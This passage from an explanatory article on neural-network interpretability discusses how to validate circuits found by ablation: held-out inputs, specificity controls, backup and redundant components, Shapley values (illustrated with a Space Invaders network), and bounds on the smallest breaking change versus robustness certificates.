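The benchmark therefore summarizes the curve in two ways. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find high-performing circuits. The area between the curve and 1 is smaller for methods whose circuits match the model, including the parts that work against the right answer.

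*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the effect of silencing selected heads changes as the number of heads increases from 1 to 800, and compares it with the effect of silencing equal numbers of random heads. It uses 1,000 outputs that the model originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong, so it can also detect when silencing heads corrects mistakes.

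### Unseen inputs

A search may pick out parts that matter only for the examples it used. Li and Subramani guarded against this by finding their circuits on 1,000 examples per task and measuring the damage on 200 others. Mueller and colleagues also keep a private test set. For the task of naming the person who receives an object, this set contains names and objects absent from the public examples.

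A low score on new inputs isn't always a sign of overfitting, however. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 using sentences about two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. But a circuit found using the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85, so those sentences were difficult for the search method in any case.

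The size of the parts also affects how well a result carries over to other examples. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each example and checked which parts recurred in at least half of the circuits. These recurring parts typically made up 88.6% of an example's circuit when the parts were whole heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. A list of important neurons from one sentence may therefore be little help in predicting which neurons matter in another.

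### Other abilities

Removing random parts as a control doesn't rule out general damage, because the circuit's parts may be important for everything the model does. Li and Subramani tested for this by also measuring accuracy on each task after removing the circuit for each of the other five. With circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A second method of finding circuits gave differences of 5.4 and 26.8 points.

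Many of the larger circuits had therefore passed the test against random parts without being specific to their tasks. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

Checks on other abilities can reveal gains as well as losses. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) identifies the ten components whose removal most reduces a model's creativity score, then removes them and tests the model on factual questions. It compares any gain in accuracy with the effects of removing 200 random components to see whether the gain is specific to those ten.

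### Time and training for recovery

A system may fail only because it has not had time to adjust. For example, the finches sang badly just after losing a brain region but normally two days later. An artificial network with fixed weights can't adjust in this way, so researchers have to retrain it without the missing part to see whether it can recover.

The networks in *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) label each item in a sequence. Some contain a normalization step that lets distant items influence each other by combining statistics from the whole sequence. Removing a component from such a network also removes this shared path, so the measured loss includes the effects of both removals. The result of removing the component differed by roughly a factor of ten from the result of retraining the network without it.

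Removing part of a trained network without retraining it measures how much the network depends on that part. Retraining after the removal shows whether a network of that design can learn to do without it. If performance recovers, that doesn't prove the original had a backup mechanism, because the network may have learned a new way to do the task during retraining.

### Removing parts in combination

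None of these controls will reveal two interchangeable parts if the researcher removes only one part at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways components can combine: AND, where a later component needs all its inputs; OR, where any one input is enough; and ADDER, where each input contributes separately.

They sorted connections in GPT-2 Small by breaking each one in a working model and, in a separate test, restoring each one in a model running on a contrasting prompt. They labeled connections that mattered only in the first test AND, those that mattered only in the second OR, and those that mattered in both ADDER. To check the labels, they removed one or two random connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing two AND connections did about as much harm as removing one. Removing a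 single OR connection did little harm, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more harm than removing one.

OR connections came almost entirely from components that did the same job, as expected of backups. The sorting depends on where researchers draw the line between a large effect and a small one. If one test yields a much longer list of important connections than the other, some ADDERs get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues kept the lists at similar lengths.

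Removing several parts together can also correct an earlier account of which parts are backups. Wang and colleagues had found eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small and described four as resembling name movers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Other heads did change when the name movers were disabled. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and another went from reducing the right name's lead by 0.36 to increasing it by 0.24.

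Experimenters must also choose how many parts to remove at once. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about pictures, removing a single head made little difference for most examples. The researchers instead removed 75% of the heads at a time. Removing more than half let them identify a smaller set of heads that accounted for the same amount of the behavior.

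Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, found a similar result in simulated networks of ten on-off nodes, where their measure of overlapping function peaked when they disturbed about half the nodes. An experimenter can detect overlap only by disturbing one of two overlapping structures and leaving the other alone. When the layout is unknown, disturbing half the nodes makes this most likely.

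### Shapley values for the gate and two routes

After removing parts in many combinations, a researcher needs a way to summarize the results. A *Shapley value* is a part's average contribution over every order in which someone could add the parts to an empty system:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \left[v(S_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^R)\right]$$

There are $n$ parts, $R$ is one order of adding them, $S_i^R$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the system's performance with a given set. In the circuit where a behavior needs gate G and at least one of routes A and B, $v$ is 1 when the behavior appears and 0 otherwise. Three parts can arrive in six orders:

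| Order of adding | Part that makes the behavior appear |
|---|---|
| G, A, B | A |
| G, B, A | B |
| A, G, B | G |
| A, B, G | G |
| B, G, A | G |
| B, A, G | G |

G completes the circuit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, while A and B get 1/6 each. Scoring each part by the loss from removing it alone gives 1, 0 and 0. The two methods also disagree about other circuits:

| Behavior requires | Scores from single removals | Shapley values |
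|---|---|---|
| G and either A or B | G 1, A 0, B 0 | G 2/3, A 1/6, B 1/6 |
| Either A or B | A 0, B 0 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| G, A and B | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| G and any one of 100 routes | G 1, each route 0 | G 100/101, each route 1/10,100 |

Single removals show what happens if one part fails while everything else works, which is what a technician needs to know about the next fault. Shapley values divide the system's total performance among its parts, and they give A and B credit that single removals miss. But unlike the degree of responsibility, they don't show how many other changes would make the behavior depend on A.

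The division of credit also depends on what the researcher counts as a part. Suppose the gate consists of two components in a row, both necessary. Counting them separately gives each component 5/12 of the credit. This raises the gate's total from 2/3 to 5/6 and lowers each route's share to 1/12, even though the circuit is the same. Shapley values for whole layers and for single neurons can therefore differ without contradicting each other.

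### A network that plays *Space Invaders*

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single removals with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections. They used an evolutionary algorithm to evolve the network to play the arcade game *Space Invaders*. A separate program reduced the screen to a few numbers, and the network chose one of six actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for people.

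They first removed each neuron and each connection individually, running 512 trials of 16 games for each removal. Then they estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which involved about 70,000 different combinations of removals.

Removing neuron 0 hardly changed the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. This is puzzling because removing the neuron also removes that connection, along with ten others.

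Neuron 0 turned out to control the action "do nothing". An input neuron, labeled −4, stimulates it, and its connection to itself holds it back. The network's play therefore depended on both connections:

| Connections removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| From neuron −4 to neuron 0 | Little change |
| From neuron 0 to itself | The player does nothing too often, and the score drops sharply |
| Both | The score recovers |

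This is a *paradoxical lesion effect*, in which a second injury undoes the harm of the first. Researchers have also seen such effects in the brains of cats and people.

Single removals understated the importance of some elements and overstated that of others. The connection from −4 to 0 looked unimportant when removed alone, but its Shapley value was strongly negative because it harms play whenever neuron 0 can't inhibit itself. Single removals also ranked two input neurons as the most important, although neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value. They suggested that neurons 4 and −5 hindered play, but the Shapley values did not confirm this.

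Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single removal disturbed the correlations between neurons' activity. The removals that disturbed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the disturbance showed no such relationship with the Shapley values. A researcher could easily have taken the match with the score as independent confirmation of the single-removal results, although both measurements came from removing one part at a time.

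The single removals correctly showed that the network can play without neuron 0, but this does not mean that neuron 0 has no influence on play. The Shapley values did not explain why the player froze. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked that out by measuring how pairs of connections interacted and then examining the neurons' activity during games.

### Interventions outside a proposed circuit

If a circuit fully explains a behavior, changing the rest of the model should make little difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on the 26 heads that researchers had identified as GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming the right person. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts and replaced heads' outputs with their outputs on a contrasting prompt:

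| Heads replaced | Fall in the right name's lead, in logits |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects added up, replacing all the heads would reduce the lead by 6.19. Instead, it reduced the lead less than replacing the circuit alone did, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other heads increase the lead when the circuit is working but reduce it when the circuit has been replaced. So the circuit doesn't fully explain the behavior, and replacing more heads doesn't always do more damage.

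Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the full model and an isolated circuit, then compared the responses. For a circuit without the backup heads, the two responses differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads that their method selected cut the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. In eight other models, heads selected in the same way also improved a circuit more than random ones did. The selected heads also did better than each model's next most important heads of the same type, a stricter comparison, in five of the eight models.

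Researchers can also remove everything outside the circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search for the smallest set of components that reproduces a single prediction when all the others are set to zero. The typical set had eight components out of 46,080. On 115 predictions where the search succeeded, eight randomly chosen components never reproduced the right token, and the eight with the largest contributions did so 7% of the time. The components therefore have to work together, and ranking them by individual contribution usually doesn't find a working set.

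Such a set may still leave out parts that matter on other occasions. Barez and colleagues point out that components outside a circuit can handle unusual cases or make a behavior more robust. An experimenter who tests the circuit on one prompt, or only on typical ones, will miss those contributions.

### The number of combinations

GPT-2 Small is small by current standards, but its 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 770 trillion sets of ten. Calculating exact Shapley values generally requires measuring performance for every possible set of parts. The 19 neurons in the *Space Invaders* network form 524,288 sets, and its 51 connections form about 2.3 quadrillion, which would take about 71,000 years to test at a thousand sets per second.

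Random sampling makes the task manageable, but halving the margin of error takes about four times as many samples. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of measurements much further. Once Gong and colleagues had a set of three heads to remove, they could test the other 141 heads as possible backups with 284 measurements. Their method depends on that starting set, so it can't replace an open-ended search.

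A search that removes one part at a time can also stop too early. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its active parts equal 1, and the full network's output always matches $x_2$. Suppose a search has left three parts, one that copies $x_2$ and two that copy $x_1$. The output is still right because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel out. Removing any single part makes it wrong for some inputs, so the search stops, even though removing both copies of $x_1$ would leave one part that always gives the right output.

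A researcher who removed one part at a time would stop at three parts and might call the result minimal. Guaranteeing even this weak minimum can take on the order of $n^2$ tests for $n$ parts. A search for the smallest set of parts that breaks a behavior can also miss a smaller set because it never tests that combination.

### Upper and lower bounds

Let $d$ be the size of the smallest change that breaks a behavior on a particular input. An attack that succeeds with a change of size $u$ proves that $d$ is no larger than $u$, since the smallest breaking change can't be larger than one that works. It doesn't rule out something smaller. A certificate that covers every change up to size $\ell$ proves that $d$ is larger than $\ell$. Together they give

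$$\ell < d \leq u$$

For example, if an attack succeeds by changing six pixels and a certificate proves that no change of four or fewer can succeed, the minimum is five or six. If the certificate also rules out changes of five pixels, the minimum is six.

A failed attack gives no lower bound on the size of the smallest change that breaks a behavior unless it has tried every possibility. If 300 random changes all fail, a researcher can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes would break the behavior. That is useful evidence about accidents, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate attack, because an adversary needs only one change that works.

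Certificates can also cover claims about a network's internal parts. Hadad and colleagues checked whether a circuit behaves like the full network throughout a region of inputs, not only at tested points. They ran the circuit and the full network side by side on the same input and used a verification program to bound the largest difference between their outputs across the region. In a second test, they held the input fixed and certified the circuit against every combination of values that the parts outside it could take as another input varied over a region.

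Their experiments used image classifiers common in verification research. Circuits chosen by testing sample points could stop matching the full network after extremely small changes to the input. The certified circuits were guaranteed not to do this within the regions covered. The verification program uses approximate limits to save time, so it may fail to prove a true claim. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence that a breaking change exists.

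### When a minimal intervention measures robustness

The size of the smallest breaking change is a proper measure of robustness when the change is of the kind a specific attacker would make. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can greatly change a whole patch of pixels, so counting scattered pixels is a poor measure of robustness to stickers. The number of critical neurons in a language model doesn't measure its robustness against people who can only type requests to it. Even someone who has the model's weights is rarely limited to silencing a few neurons, because they could retrain the model.

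The search must also come close to the true minimum, because a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, as SparseFool did compared with CornerSearch. The best evidence is a certificate proving that no attack much smaller than the smallest one found can succeed. Without one, researchers can compare several strong attacks that search in different ways, but the smallest change they find is still only an upper limit on the true minimum.

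Finally, the claim must cover only that threat. "No change to three pixels alters the network's answer on 90 of these 100 digits" is a valid claim about robustness if a certificate supports it. It doesn't cover blurred images or slight changes to every pixel, or describe how the network recognizes digits.

The size of the smallest breaking change is often the wrong measure of how well a system withstands random faults. In the system with a gate and 100 routes, breaking the gate alone stops the behavior, but a single random fault stops it only about 1% of the time. An operator estimating how often the system will fail needs the 1% figure, while an engineer who must guarantee that it survives any single fault needs the minimum and would have to add a second gate.
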